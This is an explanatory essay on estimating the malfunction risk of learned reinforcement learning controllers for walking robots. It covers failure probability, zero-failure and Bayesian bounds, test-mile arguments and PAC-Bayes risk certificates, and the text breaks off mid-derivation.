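# Estimating the risk of malfunction before a reinforcement learning controller is deployed in a physical system

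## What malfunction risk means for a learned controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Engineers define a numerical score for good behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the controller over many attempts until the score is high. Walking robots are one of its clearest successes in the physical world. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make four-legged and humanoid robots walk. It also calls verifying and certifying such controllers an open problem.

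A four-legged robot that walks inspection rounds in a factory malfunctions if it falls. Before the factory deploys the robot, someone has to estimate how likely a fall is, and the estimate depends on exactly what they measure.

### From reward to policy

The robot's *state* at any moment includes the angles of its joints, the speed and tilt of its body, and the ground under its feet. Sensors measure part of this state. The controller responds with an *action*, typically a target position for each joint, about 50 to 200 times a second. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly because of things the controller can't influence, such as a patch of oil. A *reward*, one number per step, scores the result. For Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* mentions reward terms for following navigation commands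 and for not falling or bumping into things.

The learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does is the *policy*, written π. One complete run of a policy, from a start state to an end condition, is a *rollout*. The *return* of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, so a failure counts for less the further ahead it lies. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and fifty decisions a second, a penalty for a fall ten seconds ahead carries less than 1 percent of the weight of the same penalty now.

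Many of the algorithms that search for a policy are *actor-critic* methods, which train two neural networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of the return, meaning the discounted rewards that will follow if the robot takes that action and then continues with the current policy. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training loop. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with a target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), which is the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference, then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Because the critic learns partly from its own estimates, its errors can build up. Common remedies are to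 train several critics and use the lowest estimate, or to compute the target from a slowly updated copy of the network.

Once training stops, engineers can *freeze* the policy, so that its parameters no longer change. Only the actor has to run on the robot.

### Why a trained policy is hard to predict

An engineer can read a conventional controller's source code and find the branch that handles a slip, but a learned policy has no such branch. Frey and colleagues say that walking policies have fewer than 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model but still far too many to read. Checking single decisions doesn't help much either. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that safe behaviour is hard to define for one state and one action at a time, because safety depends on the sequence. For example,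 a foot placement that looks odd may be the start of a good recovery.

A training algorithm that produced a reliable walker last time cannot be relied on to do so again. Training uses random numbers throughout, and a *seed* is the number that determines them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs on a simulated running robot with identical settings and different seeds. Splitting the ten into two groups of five gave average learning curves that differed by a statistically significant amount, as if two different algorithms had produced them. Bad starting points alone do not explain such variation. In experiments for *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), pairs of runs that shared only their initial network and first experience ended up almost uncorrelated. On some tasks, most of the spread came from a few runs that never learned at all.

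Seeds can also differ in ways that don't show up in simulated return. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot arms that learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the policy rotated the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on hardware. The team now trains several seeds, adds noise to the actions and keeps the policy that performs best under that noise.

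Evidence about malfunction has to come from testing the policy that will be deployed. Researchers often train with many seeds to see how much the results vary; *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 30 for each method and task. This evaluates the algorithm, but only one policy is deployed, and the spread across seeds differs from the uncertainty about that policy. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, distinguishes the two. On one simulated task, the policies from three training seeds had success rates of 82.5, 85 and 92.5 percent, from 40 trials each. With so few trials, the 95 percent intervals for the best and worst policies overlap, so the gap may be due as much to chance in the trials as to the seeds.

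### Falls, failure probability and certificates

A *malfunction*, or failure, is a rollout that breaks a stated safety condition, which must be written in terms that a computer can check. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, documentation for a popular set of simulated robots, describes a check that counts a robot as "unhealthy" when the height of its body is outside a set range, which is 0.48 to 0.68 metres in the example for the four-legged ANYmal robot. Other tasks need several conditions. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, count a simulated landing as safe only if position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch and the contact of both landing legs are all within limits.

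The *operating distribution* is the assumed frequency of each start state, disturbance and fault that the controller will meet. The *failure probability* is the chance that a rollout drawn from that distribution ends in malfunction. In symbols, with ζ for one set of conditions and D for the operating distribution:

p(π) = E over ζ ~ D of P(malfunction | π, ζ).

In a hypothetical example, the inspection robot falls in 0.1 percent of rollouts on dry floors and 5 percent on wet ones, and 2 percent of all rollouts are on wet floors. Its overall failure probability is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.2 percent.

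Engineers can't know p(π) directly, so they estimate it by *validation*, testing the frozen policy on rollouts that were not used in training. Training rollouts would make the policy look better than it is, because the algorithm shaped it to do well on them. Engineers can then use the validation results to compute a *risk certificate*, an upper bound on a stated expected loss or failure probability that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. An example is "At most 1 percent of rollouts end in a fall, with 95 percent confidence." The *confidence level* is 1 − δ, where δ, here 0.05, is the allowed probability that the certificate is wrong because the validation sample was unrepresentative by chance. *Tightness* is how close the bound is to the true value. If the true value is 0.2 percent, a bound of 30 percent is valid but too loose to be useful.

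In learning theory, "risk" means the expected value of whichever loss is chosen, so it is important to check which loss a certificate covers. The certificates of Tasdighi and colleagues bound the error in predicting a policy's return, and that error could be low even for a robot that fell often, if its falls were predictable.

Certificates matter because they inform the decision whether to deploy a controller. A *false approval* is a decision to deploy one that does not meet the required reliability. If the evidence is insufficient, the robot can stay with a *fallback controller*, a simpler, trusted controller that also takes over if the learned policy leaves its limits. The robot's *safety case* is the wider argument, with supporting evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use.

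### Higher return, more falls

A high return is not a reliable sign of safety, even though reward designers penalise falling. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated task, the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over, and the return combines speed and staying upright in a single number.

This example uses two invented policies for the inspection robot. Each rollout lasts a minute unless the robot falls, which ends it early. The reward is one point per metre walked, a fall subtracts 20 points, and there is no discounting.

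| | Policy A (fast) | Policy B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in a rollout without a fall | 100 m | 80 m |
| Average distance before a fall | 50 m | 40 m |
| Failure probability | 4% | 0.5% |
| Average return | 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × (50 − 20) = 97.2 | 0.995 × 80 + 0.005 × (40 − 20) = 79.7 |

Policy A has a clearly higher average return but falls eight times as often. In this example, a larger penalty for falling would reverse the ranking only if it exceeded 520 points, more than five times what a perfect minute of walking earns. Even then, the average return would not show how often the robot falls, because many combinations of speed and falls give the same average.

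In Jiang and Yang's simplified landing simulator, reward generally rose over training, but the share of safe landings fell from 89.8 percent after 2 million training steps to 78.9 percent after 4 million, and was 87.2 percent after 8 million. Some of that variation may be sampling noise, but the results give little support for choosing a policy by its reward. A cruder problem is *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high return through behaviour its designers did not want. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, putting its cargo at some risk.

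### Four questions behind one figure

So return is the wrong quantity, and failure probability is a better one. But saying only that the robot has "a 0.2 percent risk" conflates four questions.

One part of malfunction risk is the probability of failure in the conditions tested. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating this probability as a separate task from finding the most likely failure, and as important for acceptance and certification. Statistical methods can estimate this part of the risk directly, though the number of test runs limits the estimate.

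Whether those conditions match service is another matter. Keep the invented robot exactly as it was and move it to a plant where 20 percent of rollouts meet a wet floor. Its failure probability goes from 0.2 to about 1.1 percent. Imrie and colleagues found a milder version in a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Over 500 random trials it met its requirements. When the testers started it close to the obstacle, the average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 to 23.5 steps, against a limit of 20, and the success rate slipped from 60.8 to 57.6 percent, against a required 60. (The dip in success is small enough to be chance in 250 trials. The extra time in unsafe zones is harder to dismiss.)

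Simulation adds its own mismatch, the *sim-to-real gap*, which is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the physical system. Frey and colleagues list feet tangled in vegetation and walking on soft ground among the situations that current simulators cannot reproduce. Kumar, a Boston Dynamics engineer who worked on Spot's backflips, told Popular Science (*Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip*) that whatever works in simulation "never works the first time" on hardware. Backflips are an extreme case, and routine walking transfers far better, but a failure probability estimated in simulation applies only to the simulator until someone has checked it against the physical system.

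The estimated risk also depends on what counts as a failure. In hardware tests for *ReLoco* (2026), researchers kicked a standing humanoid 47 times. It stayed up five times, fell and got up by itself 34 times, and in the other eight tests the hardware protection cut in at once. If any fall is a malfunction, the robot failed in at least 34 of the 47 tests. If only a fall without recovery counts, it failed in at most eight, depending on how the shutdowns are classified. The right definition depends on the site. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* warns that a fall can injure bystanders, tells people to stay at least two metres away, and restricts the robot to places where a fall would not create an unacceptable risk. A fall in an empty corridor adds as much to the failure count as one at the top of a staircase with someone below. Training robots to fall softly, as in *Robot Crash Course* (2025),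 can reduce the damage without changing that count.

An average can also fall within a limit that individual runs exceed. In Imrie and colleagues' example, a vehicle was supposed never to spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. The evidence was a mean of 15.5 steps, but many individual runs could still have exceeded 20.

Finally, validation results apply only to the frozen policy that was tested. Boston Dynamics recreates falls from its test robots in simulation, retrains the policy on them and ships the result as a software update. This is sensible and probably reduces falls, but it produces a new policy that the old certificate does not cover. Tasdighi and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning can change behaviour drastically during training, so a small amount of retraining could still change behaviour a lot.

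### From rollouts to hours

People who run machines think in failures per hour, but validation produces failures per rollout. Converting between the two requires the length of a rollout, which in a simulator is the number of steps times the duration of each step. The Farama Foundation recommends steps of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds. A rollout of 1,000 steps at 0.05 seconds each lasts 50 seconds, so an hour of walking contains 72 rollouts.

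At a failure probability p of 0.2 percent per rollout, the inspection robot falls about 0.14 times an hour, or once every seven hours. The chance of at least one fall in n rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 68 percent for an eight-hour shift of 576 rollouts. Even with a success rate of 99.8 percent per rollout, the robot falls during about two shifts in three. Boston Dynamics gives a mean time between falls of "hundreds of hours" for the model-based controller that Spot used before its learned policy. At 300 hours, that would be one fall in 21,600 rollouts of this length.

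The arithmetic assumes that falls occur at a steady rate and that an hour of service resembles 72 separate tests. The resulting estimate may be too high because each simulated rollout starts afresh, often from a deliberately awkward position, or too low because rollouts can miss problems that build up slowly, such as a motor that overheats after forty minutes. Hours of service also need a definition, since a robot parked on its charger accumulates hours without any chance of falling.

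A short hardware trial without a failure is weak evidence of a low failure rate. The humanoid in *ReLoco* walked outdoors for about ten minutes in total without a fall, but a robot that falls once an hour on average would do the same about 85 percent of the time.

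## What a finite number of test runs can prove

Suppose the inspection robot completes 59 validation rollouts without falling. The observed failure rate is zero, but the robot could still fall in a later run. The factory can calculate how high the failure probability could be before 59 runs without a fall would be unlikely.

### Runs without a failure

If the failure probability is p, one rollout passes with probability 1 − p. When the rollouts are independent and their conditions come from the operating distribution, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which this probability has shrunk to δ:

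(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, or p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If a policy completes n independent rollouts without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability at confidence 1 − δ is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = δ. A policy with a higher failure probability would complete all n rollouts without a failure less than a fraction δ of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about ln(1/δ)/n. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For 59 rollouts without a failure, the exact bound is just under 5 percent.

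The table shows how many rollouts it takes to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is no higher than a given level.

| Claimed limit on p | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

If each rollout lasts 50 seconds, supporting the 5 percent claim takes 49 minutes of walking, and supporting the 0.1 percent claim takes about 42 hours. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes nearly five years, and a robot at that limit could still fall about once every 14,000 hours.

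If the robot falls once in 59 rollouts, the upper bound on its failure probability rises from 5 to 7.8 percent. Meeting the 5 percent target with one failure takes 93 rollouts, almost 60 percent more, and the factory has to plan for all 93 from the start. If it plans to stop at 59 when all pass and otherwise go on to 93, a robot with a true failure probability of 5 percent is accepted about 7.5 percent of the time.

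The independence of the rollouts matters as much as their number. Jiang and Yang justify assuming independence in their landing simulator by drawing new starting conditions, disturbances and random seeds for every rollout. Independence is harder to achieve on hardware. If a robot walks ten times on each of six floors, and whether it falls depends almost entirely on the floor, the 60 rollouts provide little more information than six would. Six rollouts without a fall give an upper bound of 39 percent on the probability of falling.

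### Exact bounds and prior beliefs

When k of the n rollouts fail, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after two statisticians. It is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer equals δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rollouts fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure bound. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a bell-curve approximation, which breaks down just where safety engineers need it. (The textbook formula for the margin of error gives a margin of zero when there are no failures.)

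Jiang and Yang point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same observed success rate, though the 200 are much stronger evidence of safety. With 95 percent confidence, the exact upper bound on the probability of failure is 26 percent after the 10 landings and 1.5 percent after the 200.

The confidence level describes how often the method errs, not how likely this robot is to be within the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers need Bayesian statistics. They start with a *prior*, a distribution for their beliefs about p before the test, and update it with the test results to get a *posterior*.

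A Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), is a convenient prior for pass/fail data. After k failures and n − k passes, a Beta(α, β) prior becomes a Beta(α + k, β + n − k) posterior. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every value of p is equally likely. With that prior, 59 rollouts without a failure give a posterior mean for p of 1/61, or 1.6 percent, and a 95 percent probability that p is below 4.9 percent, which is almost the same as the exact bound.

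A stronger prior changes the answer a lot. Suppose that before testing, an engineer thinks p is as likely to be below 0.1 percent as above it, which Beta(1, 693) expresses. After the same 59 clean rollouts, the 95 percent limit is 0.4 percent, more than ten times lower than with the weaker prior. The limit is this low almost entirely because of the prior, since the rollouts only reduce the engineer's probability that p exceeds 0.1 percent from 50 to 47 percent.

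### Very low failure rates

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) turned this observation into a general argument about critical software. They started from the requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. They note that even this rate corresponds to about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

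They worked in continuous time. Failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, the software has run for t₀ hours without one, and a gamma distribution with parameters a and b expresses the prior belief about λ. The probability of surviving another t hours is then

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

They represented ignorance with a flat prior on λ (a = 1, b = 0). The formula then becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. After any failure-free period, an observer who started from ignorance should therefore expect a 50 percent chance of another failure-free period of the same length. For the humanoid that walked outdoors for ten minutes without a fall, the chance of not falling is 50 percent over the next ten minutes and about 2 percent over an eight-hour shift. To have a 50 percent chance of 10⁹ more hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched 10⁹ failure-free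 hours.

The flat prior is too pessimistic for most real systems, since it gives a rate of a thousand failures an hour as much weight as a rate of one. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic, so they also tried informative priors. In one of their examples, someone who has seen 1,000 hours without failure can give even odds of reaching a million only if they had already put the odds at 46 percent before the test. In another example, the figure was 49.9 percent. This argument is more persuasive than the one based on the flat prior because it doesn't depend on assuming total ignorance.

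*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with classical statistics. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Testing ten copies until the first one failed would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would still take about 114 years. A reliable estimate would need far more than one failure, so these are minimum times.

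If a learned policy and its fallback each failed once in 1,000 rollouts, and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli show how much such an estimate depends on independence. In their example, three programs that each fail once in a million executions run once a second and vote on the output. If their errors were unrelated, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason: some inputs are hard for everybody. An oily ramp, for example, is likely to cause trouble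 for both the learned policy and the fallback.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing to reach their target if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because flight controllers handle ten or more inputs a second. It is relevant to reinforcement learning because engineers who train in simulation can already run huge numbers of rollouts. A thousand simulated robots, each running at real-time speed, would complete the three million rollouts needed for a one-in-a-million claim in about 42 hours.

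So sample size is much less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, at least in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment accurately reproduces real conditions and whether the program that decides pass or fail can be trusted. For a robot in a simulator, I expect those doubts to limit what testing can prove long before three million rollouts.

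### Test miles for automated vehicles

The best-known application of the zero-failure bound is the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which treated each mile driven as a trial. Human drivers in the United States were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

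Realistic questions take more driving to answer. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the vehicles are safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles if the vehicles' death rate is 20 percent lower, and 215 billion if it is 5 percent lower. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

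The conclusion depends on which failure the testers count. The zero-failure distance is 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which the same fleet could drive in about a month. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) cites the report for the claim that testing alone is intractable in open environments. That claim is right for deaths but too broad for minor collisions. Peter Bishop made a similar point in an early exchange about the report on a mailing list for safety engineers, saying that about a million miles would be enough for crashes. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do.

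Another objection is that 100 cars is an arbitrary number. Derek Jones correctly calculated on the same list in 2025 that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could show before allowing mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 is mass operation. The public would already have been exposed to the risk by the time the evidence was available.

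RAND later argued for accepting some of that risk. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) summarises a follow-up report in favour of early deployment, even though road tests cannot prove safety in advance. That is a judgement about trading present risks against future benefits, and it does not change the statistical limits of road testing.

### What a clean record leaves open

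Ordinary testing could establish a limit of 0.1 percent per rollout for the inspection robot. Even a valid bound at that level would not fully measure the risk, however many more rollouts of the same kind were run.

Suppose policy A is sound, and policy B behaves identically except that it makes the robot fall whenever it turns on a wet ramp with a heavy load, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts. The chance that 3,000 validation rollouts all miss this combination is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. When they do miss it, the test data for A and B are the same, so any method that uses only those data must give both policies the same certificate.

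No formula can improve on the zero-failure bound using the same evidence. Suppose a method reported some limit u after n clean rollouts, with u below 1 − δ^(1/n). For a policy whose failure probability lies between those two values, all n rollouts would be clean with probability greater than δ, and the method would be wrong each time. To get a tighter bound, engineers need something besides passes and failures, such as an analysis of the network's parameters or an assumption that similar states lead to similar outcomes. That assumption is less reliable for walking, because a foot that lands a centimetre further on may miss the step.

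The bound also belongs to the test distribution. Let η be the *total variation distance* between test and service conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The distributions then overlap in a share 1 − η of their rollouts. In the worst case everything outside the overlap fails, so

failure probability in service ≤ p + η.

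If an improved inspection robot passes 3,000 rollouts, 60 of them on wet floors, its bound is 0.1 percent. If it then moves to a plant where 20 percent of rollouts involve a wet floor instead of 2 percent, η is 0.18 and the bound for service rises to 18.1 percent.

That is very pessimistic, because it allows for a fall in every additional wet rollout. Engineers who know that the floors are the only difference can bound the risk of a fall on each kind of floor separately. With 97.5 percent confidence in each bound, and so at least 95 percent in both together, the limits are 0.13 percent on dry floors and 6.0 percent on wet ones. Weighting them by the new frequencies gives 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 6.0, or about 1.3 percent. Most of that comes from having tested only 60 wet rollouts, and it is easy to run more.

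Simulation can't show how large η must be to cover differences that nobody has identified. If 1 percent of service rollouts pass through vegetation that the simulator cannot reproduce, η is at least 0.01, and the bound can't go below 1 percent however long the simulator runs. Engineers could try to cover the whole sim-to-real gap by applying η to complete trajectories, but η may then be close to 1 even for a good simulator. A small, constant error in joint friction can leave the distributions of simulated and real trajectories with almost no overlap, though the robot walks equally well in both.

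Failures that the definition leaves out are not counted. Jiang and Yang's safety conditions apply at touchdown, so a craft that nearly hit a mast on the way down and then landed perfectly would count as safe. The checking program can also miss failures that the definition includes. Doubling the bound corrects for a program that misses half of them at random, but no multiplier corrects for one that misses a whole kind of failure.

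### After a repair

If the robot falls in rollout 2,000 and the team retrains the policy, the 1,999 clean rollouts don't count as tests of the new policy. The new policy is presumably better, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad software repair can increase the failure rate without limit. Their remedy was a long run of the repaired program without failure. The problem is arguably worse with retraining, because a programmer can often confine a repair to a few lines, while retraining may adjust every parameter in the network.

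Even when every repair works, progress slows, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system in which engineers fixed a fault after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

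Repeated attempts also make false approval more likely. A policy with a 5 percent failure probability has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of passing 59 rollouts. If a team trains up to ten such policies and stops at the first that passes, the chance that one passes is 39 percent. Each test is valid for its own policy, but a certificate based only on the passing test does not account for the team's other chances to pass.

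Wear changes how a robot responds to commands, even when the policy is fixed. Validation results therefore apply to a robot with 2,000 hours on its gearboxes only if the operating distribution used for testing included worn robots.

### Conventional controllers

Nobody quantifies the full risk of conventional controllers either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidelines for airliner software of the time, which set no numerical limit on software errors because the methods of estimating them were not good enough. They add that hardware certification traditionally covered physical breakdowns but not design mistakes. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, quotes a British aviation official conceding that his authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

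The reply succeeds against anyone who would ban learned controllers until their risk is completely known, since that standard would ground most aircraft. It is less convincing as an argument that learned controllers deserve the same trust as conventionally engineered systems. Littlewood and Strigini list several other grounds for confidence in conventional engineering: simple designs, small changes from a version that has already worked well in service, and safety margins that let engineers test under more stress than the system will meet in use. They thought these helped less with software than with bridges or engines. They probably help even less with a network that has millions of parameters, though a team could keep the training set-up simple and change it in small steps.

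Engineers can also design the system so that the controller needs only modest reliability. Under British nuclear industry guidelines from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safeguards. For a stair-climbing robot, one such safeguard would be to keep people off the staircase while the robot climbs.

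Measurement can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. It also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers had attributed to them fixed numerical limits that they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect.

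### Evidence from before the test

Strigini's main criticism of Kalra and Paddock is that they give no weight to the design reviews, simulation and track tests that come before a car is driven on the road. But representing that evidence with a full prior distribution can amount to assuming the conclusion, as the engineer's Beta(1, 693) prior showed. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied to automated vehicles, assessors state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

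In a simple version, the assessors say they have confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a level comfortably better than the required limit L. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above L, where a bad policy is most likely to survive the test. After n clean rollouts, the probability that the policy meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

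Suppose the limit L is 0.1 percent and the assessors are 90 percent confident that the inspection robot falls in at most one rollout in 10,000. They then need 830 clean rollouts to reach a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is at most L, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure bound, which saves about 30 hours of walking on hardware. But if their initial confidence is only 50 percent, they need about 3,270 clean rollouts, more than if they had ignored the prior evidence. A single fall leaves this simple version of the method with no guarantee, because the assessors' confidence in "at most one in 10,000" could rest entirely on the possibility that the policy never fails, which the fall rules out. To get any further, they would have to specify a more detailed prior.

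The source of the 90 percent therefore matters a great deal. It could come from a good record with similar policies. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessors began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 percent after eight successes. But a success here means a policy with a failure probability below one in 10,000, and showing that for just one policy at 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 rollouts without a failure. A company with a large fleet in service might have such records for eight earlier policies, but a team deploying its first robot will not.

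Rollouts are easier to run in simulation than on hardware, and thirty thousand simulated ones could justify strong confidence about the simulated robot. To extend that confidence to the real robot, the assessors also have to estimate the probability that the simulator is accurate enough. If their estimate is 80 percent and they have no other evidence, their confidence before hardware testing can't reasonably be much above 80 percent, and the number of failure-free hardware rollouts they need rises from 830 to about 1,730.

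## A risk certificate computed from 100 validation rollouts

A method that uses only passes and failures cannot improve on the zero-failure bound. But a validation rollout also records a state, an action and a reward for every step, so 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps each supply 100,000 observations. Tasdighi and colleagues use this larger record to compute risk certificates for deep actor-critics. They argue that engineers rarely deploy such controllers in physical systems mainly because no validation scheme quantifies the risk of malfunction. They also claim that a small number of rollouts can produce certificates tight enough to consider for practical use.

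The certificates are valid only for the loss they bound, and only if the samples are independent. Both conditions cause problems when the malfunction is a fall.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Validation avoids overly optimistic results by using fresh data. Under *PAC-Bayes* theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), a predictor can instead be evaluated on the same data used to choose it, with a penalty added for how much the data influenced that choice.

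The theory deals with distributions over predictors instead of single predictors. Before seeing the data, the engineer picks a distribution P₀, called the prior. After seeing the data, the engineer picks another, P, called the posterior. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian statistics, the prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule. The certificate is still valid if the prior is badly chosen, but its bound on the risk is looser.

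The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/P₀(h)), summed over all predictors h.

Suppose there are 50 candidates and the prior gives each the same weight. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero. Spreading the posterior's weight evenly over the best five candidates gives a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, and putting all of it on one gives ln 50, about 3.9.

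The theorem also uses the divergence between two numbers a and b from 0 to 1, written with small letters:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Let L̂(P) be the average loss on N samples, and L(P) the expected loss on new samples from the same source. Both are averages over predictors drawn from P. In the version that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, take from the mathematician Andreas Maurer, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

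kl(L̂(P)‖L(P)) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N.

This inequality is the *PAC-Bayes-kl bound*. The certificate is the largest value of L(P) that satisfies it, which we can find with a simple search. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the samples must be independent.

With N = 100, δ = 0.025 and a loss of zero on every sample, the certificate is 6.5 percent if the posterior equals the prior. It rises to 10 percent if the posterior puts all its weight on one candidate out of 50. The zero-failure bound for a single policy fixed in advance is 3.6 percent at the same δ, so allowing the policy to be chosen after seeing the data raises the bound. The increase is modest for 50 candidates but can be much larger for a neural network.

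### Priors fitted to part of the data

A *Bayesian neural network* has a distribution, usually a bell curve, for each weight instead of a single number. If a weight's mean is μ₀ in the prior and μ in the posterior, and its standard deviation is σ₀ in both, that weight adds (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) to the KL divergence. Shifting one mean by one standard deviation therefore adds 0.5, so shifting 10,000 means that far adds 5,000.

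For example, a hypothetical network with 10,000 weights, 20,000 samples and an average loss of 0.02 would have a certified bound of 28 percent at δ = 0.025, fourteen times the observed loss. More samples would lower the bound, but slowly.

A *data-informed prior* avoids most of the penalty. The engineer splits the samples in half, fits a network to the first half and uses it as the prior. The posterior then starts from a network that already predicts well and moves only a little. If each weight moves a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 50. Only the second half of the samples can be used to compute the bound, since the prior was fitted to the first, but with the same observed loss the bound still drops to 3.9 percent.

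The drawback is that the half of the data used to build the prior cannot also be used to certify the result. Using more data for the prior improves it but leaves fewer samples for the certificate.

### The recursive bound

Tasdighi and colleagues adopt a recently introduced method, *recursive PAC-Bayes*, which is meant to ease this trade-off. It divides the data into T portions and fits a sequence of posteriors P₁, P₂, …, P_T, each of which serves as the prior for the next. At every step after the first it bounds the *excess loss*, which is the loss of the new predictor minus a fraction κ of the loss of the old one. The identity behind it is

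L(P_t) = [L(P_t) − κL(P_(t−1))] + κL(P_(t−1)).

If E_t is an upper bound on the part in square brackets, and B_(t−1) is an upper bound on the old predictor's loss, then

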